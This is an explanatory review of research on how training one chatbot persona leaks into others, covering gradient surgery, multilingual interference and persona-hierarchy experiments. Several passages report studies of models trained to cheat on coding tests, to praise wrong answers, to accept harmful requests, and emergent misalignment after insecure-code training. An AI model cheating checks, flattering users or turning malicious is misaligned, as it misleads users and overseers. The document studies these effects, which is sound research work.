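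That is impressive for a calculation made before training, but it mostly identified which questions had answers that were easy to change, and it was much worse at ranking training data by danger. A step on harmless chat pointed more strongly towards misaligned answers than a step on insecure code, with a cosine of 0.023 against 0.019. When Nadaf compared insecure code with the same code presented as teaching material, the insecure version had the stronger predicted effect in 69% of the groups. Once trained, however, the models given the teaching version wrote misaligned answers at least as often. For personas, a similar calculation might show which presets are easiest to disturb, but not which training set will disturb them.

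Other work starts from a known change in behaviour and looks for the examples that caused it. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had become misaligned from training on insecure code. It compared the gradients of their harmful answers with those of 12,000 coding examples, half of them insecure. In a Mistral model, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a Qwen model, it did so only 60.4% of the time.

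Reddy and colleagues also used such scores to remove the 20% of examples in Tulu 3, an open dataset for refining language models, whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers. When models were trained on the remaining examples, the success rate of an automated attack on their safeguards fell by up to 22%. Scoring all 939,343 examples took about an hour on eight H100 chips, so a company could feasibly run a similar search for examples that match a persona's tic.

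The examples that such a search finds may not contain the tic. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained small language models on controlled data to check whether examples identified as influential were relevant. On average they were, but they did not always have the target property themselves. A filter for creature words could therefore miss some of the examples that make goblins more likely. Text similarity is a poor substitute for gradients here. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) found almost no relation between how similar the training data was to a test and how much the training helped. The correlation was 0.112, which could easily be due to chance.

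Interference also depends on which weights the personas share. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) scored attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information between positions in the text. They multiplied how far each head's gradients for safety and general ability opposed each other by how much general ability depended on that head relative to safety. The score correlated at 0.73 to 0.95 with the general ability lost per unit of safety gained. Opposition alone was not enough, because a head can have conflicting gradients and still contribute little to either objective.

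*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) tested the role of shared components more directly, using 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks such as sentiment analysis and translation. Training on one task usually made the model worse at the other, and the drop in performance tended to be larger when the two tasks relied on more of the same components. Freezing those components during training prevented part of the drop. The rest must have come through components the analysis had not identified as shared.

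## The view that conflicting gradients are the main problem

Two objectives trained on the same weights can push those weights in opposite directions. On one view, this is the main reason training one persona disturbs another, and the persona with the weaker gradient or less data is learned less well. This view suggests removing the part of each gradient that opposes the others before each update, which would let the personas keep sharing every weight. Most of the evidence comes from multi-task learning, in which one network is trained on several tasks at once.

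### Gradient surgery

Yu and colleagues argue that conflict does serious damage only alongside two other conditions. One task's gradient must be much larger than the other's, so that it dominates their sum. The loss must also curve sharply upwards along the step, so that the gradients overstate the dominant task's gain and understate the other task's harm. Their method, PCGrad, leaves the gradients alone unless $g_A \cdot g_B < 0$. When the gradients do conflict, it replaces them with

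$$g_A' = g_A - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_B\|^2}\, g_B, \qquad g_B' = g_B - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_A\|^2}\, g_A,$$

and follows the sum $g_A' + g_B'$. With more than two tasks, it repeats the projection for each conflicting task in random order.

Take $g_A = (1, 0)$ and $g_B = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length 1 and their inner product is $-0.6$, so

$$g_A' = (1, 0) + 0.6\,(-0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, 0.48).$$

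The inner product of this new gradient with $g_B$ is $-0.384 + 0.384 = 0$, so to a first approximation, a step along it no longer affects B's loss. It still improves A, but only 64% as fast as the original gradient. The same rule turns $g_B$ into $(0, 0.8)$.

The two altered gradients add up to $(0.64, 1.28)$. The originals add up to $(0.4, 0.8)$, which points in the same direction, so surgery only makes the step 1.6 times longer here. With any two conflicting gradients of equal length, surgery lengthens the step without changing its direction.

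Surgery changes the direction when the lengths differ. If $g_B$ is a tenth of its original size, $(-0.06, 0.08)$, the plain sum is $(0.94, 0.08)$, and a small step along it raises B's loss by 0.05 times the step size. Surgery gives $(0.64, 0.56)$, which lowers both losses, though B's only slightly. The method therefore protects the task with the weaker gradient but makes slower progress on the other.

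Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on image tasks and on a simulated robot arm. They split CIFAR-100, a set of labelled pictures, into 20 classification tasks. One shared network with PCGrad classified 71% of the pictures correctly, against 67.7% for separate networks. The gains were larger on the robot arm, where PCGrad learned all ten tasks in one set and about 70% of another set of 50. An ordinary shared network learned fewer than half in each set. Separate networks eventually did as well as PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples for the ten tasks and 15 million more for the 50. Longer updates alone can't explain the improvement, because a version that changed only the length of the update did much worse.

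### Languages that share a model

A multilingual model is closer to a model with several personas, since one network has to write in several ways. In *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020) trained small language models on each of six languages, including French and Telugu, either alone or together with English. Adding English lowered the average score from 86.9 to 84.7 for recognising names, 91.4 to 88.4 for tagging parts of speech, and 62.0 to 58.6 for answering questions.

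Comparisons of the gradients every ten steps showed that, early in training, French and Arabic gradients each had a negative cosine with English ones, while gradients from two English batches had a positive cosine with each other. Arabic conflicted with English more than French did. This fits the view that conflict causes the damage, but it is only a correlation.

Joint training did not consistently hurt the languages with the least data. At recognising names, Telugu dropped 5.9 points, Hindi dropped 0.8 and Swahili gained 1.0. When Wang and colleagues cut the French data to 100,000 sentences, French began to benefit from English, because a model trained only on that small French sample overfitted. English scored about the same whether it was trained with all of the French data or only the sample.

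Model size explains much of the variation in translation. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, measured interference as the relative difference between the loss of a model trained on one language pair and that of a model trained on several:

$$I = \frac{L_{\text{alone}} - L_{\text{joint}}}{L_{\text{alone}}}.$$

A negative value means that the other languages did harm. The main tests used 15.2 million English–Spanish sentence pairs and varied the amount of French, Czech, Russian and Chinese. When Spanish made up a fifth of the data, the other languages made Spanish translation much worse in models with 11 million and 44 million parameters. At 176 million parameters the harm disappeared, and at 705 million the other languages clearly helped. When the model trained on all the Spanish data, the choice and number of other languages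 made little difference.

These results contradict the expectation that the rarer objective is harmed most. Interference mainly affected language pairs with plenty of data of their own, when a small model also had to learn a great deal of other data. When Shaham and colleagues trained their largest model on only 3.8 million Spanish sentence pairs and 32 times as much data from the other languages, its Spanish loss was more than 10% lower than that of a model trained on those Spanish pairs alone.

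The balance of the data also matters. Developers often set it with a temperature $T$, sampling each language in proportion to its share of the data raised to the power $1/T$. If two languages make up 90% and 10% of the data, $T = 1$ keeps those proportions, while $T = 5$ changes them to about 61% and 39%. In the smaller models, a higher temperature helped the rare languages and hurt the common ones. In the two larger models, the usual $T = 5$ was often worse for both groups than $T = 1$ or $2$. The severe interference in some earlier reports may therefore have come from a badly chosen mixture.

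### Conflict inside adapters, attention heads and rewards

Companies can adapt a large language model by training an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stay frozen. In LoRA, the most common kind, the change to a weight matrix is a product $BA$ of two thin matrices. Their inner dimension, the rank, limits how varied the change can be. *Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this limit makes conflict worse because several tasks must fit their changes into a very small space.

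Yang and colleagues' method, Ortho-LoRA, applies Yu and colleagues' projection rule separately to the matrices $A$ and $B$, so two tasks that conflict in one matrix can still keep a useful common change in the other. They trained adapters for RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model, on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, spotting paraphrases and rating sentiment. Separate adapters averaged 89.9, a shared one 88.4, and a shared one with projection 89.6. Projection recovered 80% of the loss, although the paper's abstract reports 95%. Training with projection took 1.4 times as long.

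Increasing the rank of the ordinary shared adapter from 8 to 32 raised its average score to 89.2. It then had more weights than the three separate rank-8 adapters combined, yet it still scored lower, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to fully explain the gap. But these gaps are under one point, and Yang and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between runs. They also compared projection only with an ordinary joint sum whose task weights were not tuned.

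Cai and colleagues looked for conflict in individual attention heads. They trained three models on safety examples, updating either all the heads or only a quarter of them. They chose some of those quarters by the heads' conflict scores. Each cell in the table below gives the average score for general ability, then for safety.

| Heads trained | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
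| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| All, with PCGrad | 59.7 / 89.8 | 74.1 / 77.0 | 38.6 / 58.9 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Quarter with lowest conflict scores | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |
| Quarter with highest conflict scores | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |

PCGrad preserved far more general ability than ordinary training on all heads, but in Qwen and Mistral it lost much of the safety gain. The comparison favours PCGrad, which used gradients from general exam questions that were absent from ordinary training. A fairer baseline would have included those questions in its training data.

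Choosing heads by conflict helped less than the comparison with full training suggests. Training a random quarter of the heads preserved most of the general ability that training the best quarter did, so much of the benefit came from training fewer heads. The conflict scores were better at identifying heads to avoid, especially in Qwen and Mistral. Computing the scores with 100 examples takes about a minute per head, or roughly 17 hours on one chip for Llama's 1,024 heads, though a company would only need to do it once.

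Two recent projects apply projection to RL. In *MCPDisCo*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with one reward for its reasoning and another for its use of software tools. They applied each reward only to the relevant part of the answer, then projected conflicting gradients. The agent's success rate on a test with real tools rose from 15.8% before training to 26.3% after it, but this gain reflects the whole training method, including the rewards. Du and colleagues caution that a negative inner product between two gradients does not by itself show that one behaviour improves while the other gets worse.

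Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, trained a model to pick out and explain terms in product descriptions. Their method beat a standard one that adds the rewards together, improving completeness by 10.5%. It arranges the objectives' gradients by priority and converts them into perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix $U$. It then projects the weighted sum of the gradients onto those directions, giving $UU^\top g_{\text{sum}}$. But the weighted sum already lies in the space they span, so this step returns it unchanged. In the published equations, only the next step alters the update, by limiting its size in each direction. The gains must come from that limit or the method's other changes, such as smoother rewards.

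### Whether a weighted sum does as well

Gradient surgery is useful only if it outperforms a plain weighted sum of the losses with well-chosen weights. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested this on translation from English into French and Chinese in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* They trained a series of models with French making up between 10% and 90% of the examples. The best of these models form a frontier along which one language can improve only if the other gets worse. PCGrad and four other multi-task optimization methods produced models on that same frontier, so changing the share of French examples would have worked just as well.

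For French and Romanian, the plain weighted sum did better than the special methods. A mixture of roughly 30% to 70% gave the best test results for both languages at once. The special methods settled on nearly equal weights and did significantly worse on new text, probably because the model overfitted to the small amount of Romanian data.

A rewriting of the surgery rule by Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, helps to explain these results. For two conflicting tasks, PCGrad follows

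$$\left(1 - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_A\|^2}\right) g_A + \left(1 - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_B\|^2}\right) g_B .$$

This is a weighted sum whose weights can change at every step. In the example with the shortened $g_B$, the weights are 1.06 for A and 7 for B. If their ratio stays about the same throughout training, a developer can set it at the start. Xin and colleagues tracked the weights implied by PCGrad and three other methods, and the weights barely changed in most runs.

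Kurin and colleagues went further and gave every task an equal weight. They added standard measures against overfitting and instability, then compared this approach with PCGrad and other methods on image tasks and the simulated robot arm. No special method consistently did better. Yu and colleagues had found a large advantage for PCGrad on the robot tasks, but it largely disappeared once the ordinary method had a larger store of past experience and better-scaled rewards. PCGrad's average on the set of 50 tasks was still slightly higher, but not significantly.

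Surgery is also slow because it needs a separate gradient for each task. On a set of 40 image tasks, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum. On the 50 robot tasks, a run took more than a week instead of 15 hours. In Xin and colleagues' translation tests, computing separate gradients cut training from about 12 steps a second to 5. Plain training of a model with four times as many layers ran at about that slower speed and improved translation for both languages. For large language models, Zhang and colleagues say surgery often takes two to three times as much compute as ordinary training, and they call it impractical. They instead use gradients from a small model to choose the training data for a larger one.

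The tests of 2022 don't settle the matter for today's language models. The networks were small, and the guarantee that a weighted sum can reach every point on the frontier holds only for convex losses, which neural networks don't have. A conflict-averse method might therefore find better compromises than any fixed set of weights. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) proposed such a method, known as CAGrad, partly out of doubt that removing the conflicting part of a gradient is always right. It starts from the average gradient $g_0$ and looks nearby for the update $d$ that most improves whichever objective would gain least:

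$$\max_d\, \min_i\; g_i \cdot d \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|.$$

A larger $c$ allows a bigger departure from the average.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, adapted this method to train language models on preferences. Each training example paired two answers and marked one as better for a given objective. In their main test, the objectives were the quality and the brevity of summaries of Reddit posts. In 60% of the 92,858 training pairs, the higher-quality summary was the longer one, so the two objectives favored different summaries.

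Chen and colleagues replaced the average in CAGrad with a weighted average, so that users could set each objective's importance. At weights of 0.8 and 0.2, CAGrad often overcorrected towards the less important objective, so they limited each objective's share of the correction to its chosen weight. They compared their method with a plain weighted sum on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using five weight settings from 0.2 to 0.8. Their method gave the best trade-off frontier in both models. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, every method improved quality in Llama, but only theirs also improved brevity.

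This directly answers Xin and colleagues, because it compares whole frontiers instead of one arbitrary choice of weights. The result held up less consistently in a second test, on helpfulness and harmlessness, where an AI judge told to put harmlessness first preferred the new method's answers less than half the time in some comparisons.

Tuning may also explain part of the advantage. Chen and colleagues chose $c$ separately for different models, with values from 0.4 to 0.8. Xin and colleagues found that trying a slightly different set of learning rates changed results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed, so a fair test has to tune the plain sum just as carefully. Chen and colleagues also prove that their method converges only to points where the gradient of the weighted sum is zero, which plain training is also meant to reach. Any lasting advantage must therefore come from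 reaching a better point of this kind or getting closer to one before training stops.

Finding good weights takes a lot of work. With seven presets, a company could fix one weight and try every combination of five values for the other six, which would take $5^6 = 15{,}625$ runs. No company would search that exhaustively, but tuning the weights well would still take many runs. Gradient surgery avoids some of the search but requires computing seven gradients for every update. Chen and colleagues' method requires both the seven gradients and well-tuned weights.

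### From tasks and languages to personas

None of these experiments involved training personas. Yu et al., Kurin et al. and Yang et al. studied tasks, while Wang et al., Shaham et al. and Xin et al. studied languages. The preference and safety experiments concern qualities that one assistant should have at the same time.

In most of Chen and colleagues' pairs, the better summary of a post for one objective is the worse one for the other, so no model can fully satisfy both. Personas needn't be incompatible in this way, because Nerdy can mention goblins while Professional avoids them. The system prompt specifies which persona to play, much as a code marked the task in Yu and colleagues' experiments and a tag marked the language in Shaham and colleagues'.

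With such a signal, conflict can even help. In the toy model of a verbal tic, which has a shared term and a separate term for each persona, suppose training pushes the tic up under Nerdy exactly as hard as it pushes the tic down under the default. The two gradients conflict, with a cosine of $-0.5$. When training adds them, the pushes on the shared term cancel and only the separate terms change, so the tic grows under Nerdy and shrinks under the default. Gradient surgery would not change the direction of this update, because the gradients have equal length.

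The pushes are rarely equal. In the earlier example, they were about 0.02 upwards under Nerdy and 0.001 downwards under the default. The table shows the resulting change in each persona's log-odds per unit of step size. In the last row, the default's examples have ten times their usual weight in training.

| Update | Nerdy | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | +0.038 | +0.018 |
| Surgery | +0.029 | −0.002 |
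| Default weighted tenfold | +0.029 | −0.0004 |

Here surgery does what its supporters hope, and stops the tic from spreading while Nerdy still learns it. A suitable weight does the same.

The two remedies give different results once the model learns anything else. Adding back the shared weight for clarity makes the full gradients agree almost perfectly, so surgery leaves them unchanged and the tic spreads as it would under the plain sum. The tenfold weight still contains the tic. Projecting each matrix separately, as Yang and colleagues suggest, might also work, but only if the conflict over goblins fell in a different matrix from the agreement over clarity.

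Experiments with real persona prompts also favour the simpler remedy. Zhao and colleagues contained the goblins in their models by mixing in default answers, which amounts to adding a second loss to the sum. They did not compare this with gradient surgery.

The effect of model size probably carries over less well to personas. Shaham and colleagues' translation models performed worse when they were too small for all their data, and larger models recovered the lost performance. A manner of speaking should need far less capacity than a language, yet goblins spread in Zhao and colleagues' models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Those models could already write with or without goblins, but they failed to learn when to do each.

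Imbalanced data may contribute to that failure. Shaham and colleagues suggest that when one language pair has far more examples than another, training does little to make a model attend to the rare pair's tag. A preset with far fewer examples than the default might have the same problem, but none of these studies tested this.

Conflict should matter most when several demands apply under the same prompt. ChatGPT's Efficient preset has to be brief and still give a good answer, which is nearly the compromise that Chen and colleagues studied. The Cynical preset has to be sarcastic and still follow the safety rules. A company might well use a conflict-averse method for these conflicts within a persona. But resolving them would not stop Cynical's sarcasm from appearing in the Professional preset.

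## The view that personas share a default character

If Cynical's sarcasm appears in Professional, one explanation is that the presets are variations on a single character. On this view, training one preset affects the others if it changes the shared character, but not if it changes only that preset's variation.

In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues turned this into a testable claim, the Persona Hierarchy Model. They propose that the default persona keeps influencing a model's answers even when a system prompt selects another persona. The other persona is "local", meaning it adds something of its own to the shared default. On their account, if a training prompt brings out a persona close to the default, training edits the shared part and the trained habit spreads to other prompts. If the prompt brings out a distant persona, training mostly edits the local part and the habit stays under that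 prompt.

The toy model of a verbal tic behaves this way if the default has no term of its own, because a change then spreads more easily from the default to Nerdy than from Nerdy to the default. For a company that offers several presets, updates to the default would then be the main danger, because they would reach every preset, while a change to Quirky might barely affect the others.

A small experiment prompted the idea. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests with no system prompt, and acceptance rose from 0 to 100%. A system prompt telling the trained model to refuse such requests reduced acceptance only to 26.2%. Conversely, the original model still refused almost a quarter of the requests when a prompt told it to accept them all. In both cases the prompt only partly overrode the default. A small model that follows instructions poorly would produce similar results,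 so the experiment is more a reason to investigate the idea than evidence for it.

### Where a default character could come from

A language model first learns to predict text of every kind, and to do that well it must model the people who appear in the text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that models learn to simulate many characters in this way, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the effect of a training example depends on what sort of character would give the answer it contains. In one experiment the paper cites, a model trained to use archaic bird names also began to state that the United States has 38 states, as a person in the nineteenth century might.

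This theory is about the Assistant and leaves open whether a model's other characters inherit the Assistant's traits. Marks and colleagues consider that possibility, which they call "persona leakage". Their evidence is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which a user's message offers two tasks, one that the Assistant usually chooses and one that it usually avoids. The message says a coin toss will decide between them and stops just before the result. The model has to finish the user's sentence, not reply to it. In one example, it chose the side of the coin that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other side 1%. The pattern held across 50 variants, while the same model before its assistant training gave the two sides roughly equal odds.

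So the Assistant's preferences can affect text in someone else's voice. Marks and colleagues offer other explanations, including preferences that belong to the network as a whole rather than to any character. They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour its characters explain.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default character more directly in *The Assistant Axis*. They prompted three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters to play 275 roles, put 240 questions to each role, and averaged the network's internal signals over the answers that were in character. They then looked for the direction along which these averages differed most. In all three models it ran from figures such as bards, ghosts and tricksters to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default persona was 3% of the way in from the consultants' end. On the nine directions with the next largest differences,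 it was far from both ends.

Lu and colleagues call the direction from the average role to the default the Assistant Axis. Pushing a model's signals along this axis towards the default made the model less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt cast it as a harmful character. The same push made base models, which have learned only to predict text, describe their job more often as that of a therapist or consultant. The default character therefore seems to be built largely from helpful people the model had already read about.

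If ChatGPT's presets fall along a similar axis, Professional should be close to the default and Cynical far from it, since "sarcastic" and "flippant" were among the traits least like the default in Lu and colleagues' Llama model. Training Professional should then affect many other personas, while training Cynical should affect few. OpenAI has not published these distances.

### Distance and spread in 120 models

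In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues measured the distance first and then the spread. They chose four behaviours: mentioning goblins, keeping mathematical reasoning short, praising the user's answer to a sum even when it is wrong, and cheating on coding tests. For each behaviour they used 15 training prompts, which ranged from "You are a helpful assistant" through secretaries and merchants to an echo of extinct societies. They did this with two base models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, producing 120 fine-tuned models.

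To place a prompt $s$, they put it in front of $N = 10{,}000$ passages of web text and averaged the network's internal signal $h_\ell$ at the last input token, separately for each layer $\ell$:

$$\mu_\ell(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_\ell(s, x_i), \qquad d(s, s_\emptyset) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}}\big[1-\cos\big(\mu_\ell(s), \mu_\ell(s_\emptyset)\big)\big].$$

Here $s_\emptyset$ is the default, with no added system prompt, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a band of nine middle layers. A distance of zero means that the average signal points in the same direction with the prompt as with the default. The distance is measured before fine-tuning, so it is a forecast.

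The forecast was fairly good. The trained habit tended to be narrower when the prompt was further from the default, with an average correlation across the four behaviours of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. The paper's abstract mistakenly reverses this, with narrowness increasing with similarity to the default. These correlations leave roughly half of the variation in narrowness unexplained in Qwen and two-thirds in Llama. When Zhao and colleagues compared only the rank order of the prompts, the correlations fell to 0.60 and 0.47, so a few extreme prompts may account for some of the relationship.

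Zhao and colleagues warn that the distance is useful only for ranking training prompts for a given behaviour, not for estimating how far a habit will spread. The prompt "Playful Mentor", the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, shows why. Its distance was the same whatever behaviour the model learned, yet mentions of goblins stayed confined to that prompt far more than undeserved praise or cheating on code did. Different starting rates may explain part of that difference.

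### Which positions carry the habit

If training near the default changes something all the personas share, the learned habit should depend on a part of the input that every persona has in common. Zhao and colleagues looked for that part with activation patching, which involves replacing some of a network's internal signals while it runs and recording what changes. They gave a fine-tuned model and its untrained original the same input, then copied the original's signals into the fine-tuned model at one layer and a few positions. If the habit became rarer, the signals they had replaced were carrying it.

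They compared patching the system prompt and the marker that opens the user's turn with patching the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which is identical under every persona. Patching had its largest effects in the middle layers. In models where the goblin habit had stayed local, patching the system prompt removed much of it and patching the assistant's marker did little. The pattern was reversed in the model trained as a "helpful assistant", where the habit had spread. Cheating on code depended mostly on the assistant's marker, and patching that marker at layer 16 in the helpful-assistant model cut cheating from 72% to 46%. Across both behaviours, narrower habits depended more on the system prompt.

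A shared default would produce this result, but so could other causes. A habit that appears whatever the system prompt contains must depend mostly on something else. The assistant's marker also comes after the network has read the system prompt and the question, so its signals can carry information about the selected persona too. The test locates the habit but doesn't show that a character carries it.

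### Moving a persona towards the default

A correlation between distance and spread could arise because distant prompts differ from near ones in some other way, such as being more unusual. Zhao and colleagues therefore changed the distance and checked whether the spread changed.

In one experiment, a model was trained in two stages, first under the default prompt and then under another. Goblin training under the default prompt cut the narrowness of later goblin training from 63.5 points to 4.8, averaged over three prompts. The separate rates in the table below make this result less decisive than it sounds. Each cell gives the rate under the second-stage prompt, then the average rate under other prompts, both in per cent.

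| Behaviour | First stage only (default) | Second stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | 40.2 / 46.4 | 63.8 / 0.4 | 72.8 / 68.0 |
| Undeserved praise | 60.5 / 52.3 | 67.1 / 46.1 | 77.5 / 70.8 |
| Cheating on code | 74.2 / 64.5 | 78.0 / 27.0 | 76.8 / 71.0 |

The first stage had already put goblins into nearly half of the answers under other prompts, so narrowness was below zero before the second stage began. It is therefore fairer to judge the second stage by how much it changed each rate. It raised the rate by 32.6 points under its own prompt and by 21.6 points under other prompts, about two-thirds as much. Without the first stage, the rate under other prompts reached only 0.4%. The earlier training did make the later training spread, but the fall in narrowness from 63.5 to 4.8 overstates the effect.

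Pairs of different behaviours avoid this problem, since training a model to mention goblins doesn't teach it to flatter users. When a model had first been trained to mention goblins under the default, later training in undeserved praise had a narrowness of 7.4 points instead of 20.7. Narrowness fell by varying amounts in every such pair. The goblin training had also moved the other prompts closer to the default, as the theory requires.

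In the second experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained the model to respond to 8,000 pieces of web text under the Playful Mentor prompt exactly as it would under the default. Then they taught it each behaviour under Playful Mentor as before. For comparison, they trained Playful Mentor to copy other personas, and trained one unrelated persona, Echo, to copy another, Amnesiac.

| First stage | Distance from default | Goblin narrowness | Praise narrowness | Cheating narrowness |
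|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful copies default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful copies Amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Playful copies Angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Playful copies Competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Echo copies Amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Copying the default brought the persona closest to it and made all three behaviours spread furthest. For cheating, narrowness disappeared. The Echo row helps in judging the size of these effects, because that training hardly changed Playful Mentor's distance but still moved praise by 9 points and cheating by 7.5. Copying the default lowered narrowness by more than that for all three behaviours. For goblins, however, a 94% cut in distance lowered narrowness by only about a sixth, so being near the default was clearly not enough to make them spread.

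This experiment also has a simpler reading. A model that learns to answer the same way with and without the Playful Mentor prompt has learned to ignore the prompt, so whatever it learns next under that prompt will also appear without it, whether or not the default is special.

### When training changes the default itself

Emergent misalignment gives independent evidence that changes to a default character carry over to other contexts. In 2025 Betley and co-authors trained models to write insecure code and found that the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) repeated this in four model families. On a scale where 100 is fully aligned, GPT-4.1's answers to open questions scored 93.3 before the training, 41.9 after training on insecure code, and 93.6 after training on secure code.

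Marks and colleagues explain this as an inference about character. A person who quietly inserts security holes is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable everywhere. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found internal signs of such a shift in four open models. Harmful training strengthened features linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those linked to being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains.

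Sarcasm is on that list, which could be a problem for a preset like Cynical. If a model has learned sarcasm and malice from the same characters, rewarding sarcasm might also make it somewhat malicious. Nobody seems to have tested this with a harmless sarcastic persona, and the link may well be too weak to matter.

However, the shift doesn't always involve a whole character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data and asked each resulting model whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned one fitted it better. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice picked the misaligned AI in 96% to 100% of runs. Models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice picked the aligned AI every time, although the legal and security models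 gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries to more than 90% of questions. When shown one of its own harmful answers beside an alternative, the insecure-code model chose its own as the more likely one only 14% of the time.

A model's behavior can therefore differ from its description of itself, and in these models the internal signals for the two were nearly independent. Even if the default character's traits are separable, every preset could still inherit some of them. But a test that asks a preset to describe itself would miss a change in its behavior.

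Costa and Vicente then tested how the other personas change when the default goes bad. They had each model play 100 roles, such as a tour guide to Himalayan flora, and rate 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times in each role. After insecure-code training, the ratings moved to the ends of the scale. In GPT-4o, ratings of 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73% of answers, compared with 48% after secure-code training. The models showed no detectable loss of general knowledge.

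Costa and Vicente call this persona-model collapse, a decay in the machinery that keeps characters distinct. The name fits some of the evidence better than the rest. In Qwen3-235B, the internal signals for different personas varied along fewer directions (10.5% fewer in the final layer). But the roles' average ratings moved 70% further apart on average across the four families. The steadier finding is that the same role became less consistent when it answered the same question again, with ratings that varied roughly four times as much as before. Training on secure code also made them vary about two and a half times as much, so even harmless training outside any role left the roles less stable. None of the roles picked up a trait from the code here, so a search for copied habits wouldn't find this interference.

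### Whether the default is special

This shows that personas share a good deal, but a hierarchy also requires the default to have a position the others don't. Two experiments on larger models suggest that personas share with each other without any of them having such a position.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma-3-27B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks and converted its choices into a score for each task. Using only the default persona, they then fitted a probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal signals that predicts the score. The probe also worked on other personas. An evil persona's preferences ran slightly opposite to the default's, with a correlation of −0.15, yet the probe's readings of that persona correlated weakly but positively with its actual preferences, at +0.24. The causal test gave a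 much stronger result. When the researchers added the probe's direction to one task and subtracted it from the other, the model chose the first task about 95% of the time, averaged over six personas. With the signs reversed, it chose that task about 5% of the time.

The personas therefore represent what they prefer in partly the same way, and training that altered this shared representation could disturb all of them. But Gilg and colleagues found that probes trained on the other personas also transferred, not just those trained on the default. In all 42 transfers from one persona to another, the probe worked better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would predict. Each probe's predictions leaned towards the preferences of the persona it was trained on, and the researchers found no sign of a single underlying set of preferences.

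*Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closer to the question because it involves training. The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about people. In half of them, a helpful character started talking about bees when told not to do something. In the other half, a dismissive character talked about crows instead. A second dataset swapped the bees and the crows. After training, the default persona showed the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of ordinary conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, the dismissive character's quirk became the more common one.

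Resemblance matters a great deal here, as Zhao and colleagues would expect, but it can be resemblance to any persona. The dismissive persona took its habits from dismissive characters rather than from the default. The researchers also note that the result is hard to reconcile with the persona selection model. A story about someone else is hardly evidence about what the Assistant is like, and no familiar type of person talks about bees when told not to do something.

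A related experiment trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, only 100 of which showed a helpful character giving harmful advice after an insult. Afterward, the default persona gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. A persona can evidently acquire habits from data that doesn't mention it, as long as the data contains a similar character.

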